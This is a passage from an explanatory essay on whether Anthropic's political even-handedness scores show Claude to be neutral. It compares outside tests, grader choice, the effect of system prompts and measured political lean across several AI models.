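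Sacks also kept up his attacks, repeating the regulatory capture charge on the *All-In* podcast in August 2026. He later said a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei answered much as he had in October 2025, saying Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. In September Sacks told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). According to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026), he also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off new calls for regulation.

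On 30 November Amodei published a letter asking Congress for five kinds of safety regulation. The proposals went far beyond SB 53's transparency rules, and one would let the government block risky training. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) said the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

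Anthropic could have tried to appease its critics and failed, so the continuing attacks don't rule out that motive. They do suggest that a bias test was a poor way to appease the administration, because most of the administration's grievances were about regulation and military use. Even on bias, Claude's caution did not satisfy everyone on the right. In November 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, asked seven AI models to compare a Democrat's endorsement of a Republican in the midterms with Democrats' reported recruitment of a candidate who had the same name as a sitting Republican senator. Ruiz (2026), in *Claude Plays Dumb on Alaska’s Two Sullivans Scheme Before IPO*, complained that Claude would not give "a definitive answer" about which tactic was dirtier. Anthropic's instructions allow Claude to keep its opinions on current political disputes to itself, so Ruiz was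 objecting to the restraint that the company had promised.

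## Does the score show that Claude is neutral?

Claude's scores of 94% and 95% mean that the grader judged it to have usually helped opposing sides about equally well. Calling Claude politically neutral is a broader claim. Tests from outside Anthropic now make it possible to check that claim, although most cover later Claude models than the two in the November 2025 post.

### Claude as its own judge

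Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers. Bias toward its own style, the usual concern when a model grades itself, matters less here than in most tests because the grader compares two answers from the same model. Any such bias would favor both answers and largely cancel out.

A political slant doesn't cancel out when Claude grades its own answers. If training has taught Claude to treat a mildly left-wing framing of immigration as plain description, Claude will use that framing in its answers and miss it when grading. A grader from another company helps only if it lacks the same slant.

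Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, came closest to an outside check in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They ran Anthropic's public prompts on newer models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90%, five points below the figure Anthropic had reported for it. GPT-5.5 also scored 90%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%. Claude therefore still passed the great majority of pairs when a rival's model was the judge, but it was level with OpenAI's model, not ahead of it. The five-point gap could come from the change of judge or from running Claude without its system prompt, as Phan and colleagues apparently did.

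People may see slant where AI graders do not. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the Stanford study that Amodei cited in October 2025. The political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven companies.

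The raters found OpenAI's models the most slanted, xAI's the second most and Google's the least, which puts Anthropic's in between. That supports Amodei's narrow claim that Claude was not uniquely biased, but it does not show that Claude is neutral. Harrison names Google and DeepSeek as the companies whose models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

Raters in the Stanford study judged the slant of an answer, while Anthropic's grader compares the quality of two answers. Hall acknowledged that users may see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

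### Calm prompts and matched subjects

A commenter on Hacker News complained that Anthropic's prompts "feel like exam questions", unlike what ordinary users type about heated subjects. OpenAI had addressed this problem in its own evaluation a month earlier. It wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One of the charged conservative questions begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control."

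OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. If Claude responds the same way, a test made of calm requests will overstate its balance.

People also use Claude for things the test does not cover, such as asking how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations and finds that only about 0.01% of those in the United States asked whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a slight lean in Claude's advice could matter more there than in an essay on abortion.

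Phan and colleagues paired the prompts differently. Anthropic asks a model to argue for and against one position, while they ask it to argue the same thing about two subjects, one associated with the left and the other with the right. For example, a model might have to argue that socialism is bad and then, separately, that capitalism is bad. They combined 50 pairs of subjects with four judgments (good, bad, right and wrong) and five phrasings, one of which ends "Don't hold back!", to make 1,000 pairs of prompts.

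This design can catch double standards that Anthropic's test would miss. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when Phan and colleagues asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique with more caveats.

Phan and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers together and looks for differences in tone and framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words or demanding more proof from one side. It then marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each answer alone and marks it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. The last column of the table gives the results on Anthropic's prompts for the models they tested on both.

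| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average of the two | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | 67.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 56.6% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 57.2% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 56.0% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | 57.0% | – |
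| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 48.4% | 53% |

Claude came third of the seven on tone and last on helpfulness. The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading because the measure averages the scores for individual answers. A model that half-helps everyone scores 50%, and so does a model that helps one side fully and the other not at all. Claude's low score therefore shows that it was cautious, possibly equally so with both sides.

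The low scores for tone are more troubling, since every model in the table fell below 50%. But 100% would not be the right target, because some of the paired subjects are poor matches. Phan and colleagues pair empathy with logic, and the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the far-right streamer Nick Fuentes. Accurate accounts of what is bad about each subject in a pair may well differ in tone. Anthropic avoids this problem by using the same issue for both requests in a pair.

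A score applies only to one model in one set-up, and a company's next model may do much better or worse. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's November test, with xAI's system prompt. Half a year later, Grok 4.3 scored 53% on the same prompts. On the matched subjects, one Grok model came first and another last.

### The system prompt

Anthropic tested Claude with its own system prompt, which asks for balance, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with none. Including the prompt is defensible because people who use Claude on Anthropic's website get it too, so the score describes the product they use. But other companies also write instructions for their chatbots, and the test left those out.

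Gemini's first place is more impressive because it was achieved without a system prompt. Claude's lead of five or six points over GPT-5 is more doubtful. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied in the rerun, which suggests that the lead might shrink or vanish if neither model had a system prompt. The tie doesn't prove this, because both models were newer and the judge was different.

Phan and colleagues also measured the prompt's effect by adding the even-handedness instructions from Anthropic's website to Opus 4.7 and repeating the test on matched subjects. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, higher than any other company's model in the table, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, lower than any of them. The average of the two barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%.

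Many answers had gone from fully to partially helpful. The prompt calls for the other side's objections, and the judge in this test penalises hedging. Someone preparing a debate speech gets a weaker draft, but someone deciding how to vote may get a better answer. Hall's results favour Anthropic here. When Hall and colleagues told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased, rated them higher in quality and trusted them more.

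Anthropic's headline score would not reveal this cost, because two equally hedged answers still count as similarly helpful.

### Equal help and political lean

Sonnet 4.5's score would be 94% whether the left got the better answer in all of the roughly 81 failed pairs or in none of them.

A model could pass every pair in Anthropic's test and still have a political lean. Phan and colleagues tested for one by giving models pairs of policy proposals, drawn from a list of 136, and asking which the US government should adopt. They used the choices to place each model on a scale with American politicians. Bernie Sanders is at −11.4, Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0, GPT-5.5 −8.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0.

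These positions are rough. The politicians' preferences came from another language model imitating them, and zero on the scale is not necessarily neutral. Still, Claude clearly fell on the Democratic side, though nearer the middle than GPT-5.5.

Among the same three models, a smaller political lean did not mean more even-handedness. Grok 4.3 was the closest to the middle but by far the worst at helping both sides equally. GPT-5.5 was further left than Claude but tied with it on Anthropic's prompts. Phan and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat both sides consistently. It then scored 98% on Anthropic's prompts, but its policy choices still put it at −5.0, the same score as Claude.

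Amodei cited the Manhattan Institute's January 2025 study and the Stanford study only to counter the claim that Claude was uniquely biased. A model can have a weaker political lean than its rivals without being neutral.

The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) examined whether the answers themselves leaned left or right. Schaul asked six models the Stanford questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results by model. Claude Opus 4.8 offered only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time, so it never offered only right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini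 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

An Anthropic spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that few people use Claude this way and that it normally has more room for context. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, supports this. Under the Post's conditions, 38% of Claude's answers gave only the left's arguments. The share fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to zero when the replication also dropped questions on which too few Democrats or Republicans held the view the Post had assigned to their side.

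Even then, the replication's AI judges, one of which was again a Claude model, rated 81.1% of those answers as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left. They rated none as further left. Claude does seem to lean slightly left, most visibly when it has no room to set out both sides.

OpenAI's evaluation divides bias into five components: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to engage without good reason. Anthropic's test measures refusals and, by comparing the two answers, something close to uneven coverage. It has no separate measure for the other three, though OpenAI found that two of them, stating opinions and amplifying the user's slant, were among the most common forms of bias in its own models.

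OpenAI's method has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. GPT-5 graded OpenAI's models, including itself. The overall result is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.107 for the older GPT-4o, and like Anthropic's score, it doesn't show which way a model leans.

### Balance and accuracy

Equal help is a poor goal where the facts favour one side. Anthropic's grader rewards good evidence, so if research strongly supports one position, an honest model will make a stronger case for it, and the pair of responses may fail. A model is more likely to pass if it pads the weaker case or holds back on the stronger one, so a perfect score on such topics would be a bad sign.

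The Post's test has the same problem. One of its questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini, the most balanced model, was the only one to offer an argument for conquest. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* gives tariffs as another example. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and Republicans used to say so, but the Post counts scepticism about them as left-leaning. The essay also cites a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that training models purely for truthfulness tends to give them a modest left-wing lean.

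Anthropic answers that making a case for a position is different from asserting it. That distinction works well for essays and stories but less well for a prompt that asks what research supports a position, because the honest reply may be that little does.

How often this matters depends on the topics. Hall told the Post that facts alone cannot settle most political questions, because the answer also depends on a person's values. For those questions, helping both sides equally is a sensible aim, even if it falls short of neutrality. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that true neutrality is impossible, since a moderate opinion is itself a political position.

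The test can also miss factual errors, because two answers with equally bad errors may still look similarly helpful. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections from Claude and three other chatbots combined.

### Near-perfect scores in 2026

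Claude's scores rose further after reaching 95% and 96% in April 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Opus 5.5 as "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5.

The highest figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), which reports that Anthropic announced 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 14 October. It also reports that the five Anthropic pages it checked did not give the number of pairs, the grader or a margin of error. The site is machine-run, so its report deserves some caution. In its own small test, which gave similar results, judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.

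When models score near 100%, the score can no longer separate good models from slightly better ones. High scores have also become easier to reach. Phan and colleagues raised Qwen3-14B from 82% to 98% with only about 1,000 training prompts, which differed substantially from Anthropic's. Anthropic can still use the score to notice if a new model does worse than the last.

Knowing which side each failed pair favoured could be more informative than the percentage. If Anthropic still uses 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% means about 14 failures. If each failure were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all 14 favouring the same side would be about 1 in 8,000. A lopsided count would be weaker evidence of bias if several failures came from one topic, but it would still be useful to know.

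Even pairs that pass can tilt to one side. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.62 to "similarly helpful", 0.30 to the left's answer and 0.08 to the right's. The pair passes, with a tilt of 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 to the left. A model with that tilt on every pair would score 100%. The score doesn't show which side a model favors, but Anthropic could measure this by averaging the tilt over all the pairs, using probabilities its grader already produces, as long as it varied which side's answer came first.

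Outside reviewers may look at a broader range of behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was working with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University on a review of how Claude handles freedom of expression, including in political conversations. Anthropic gave no date for the results.
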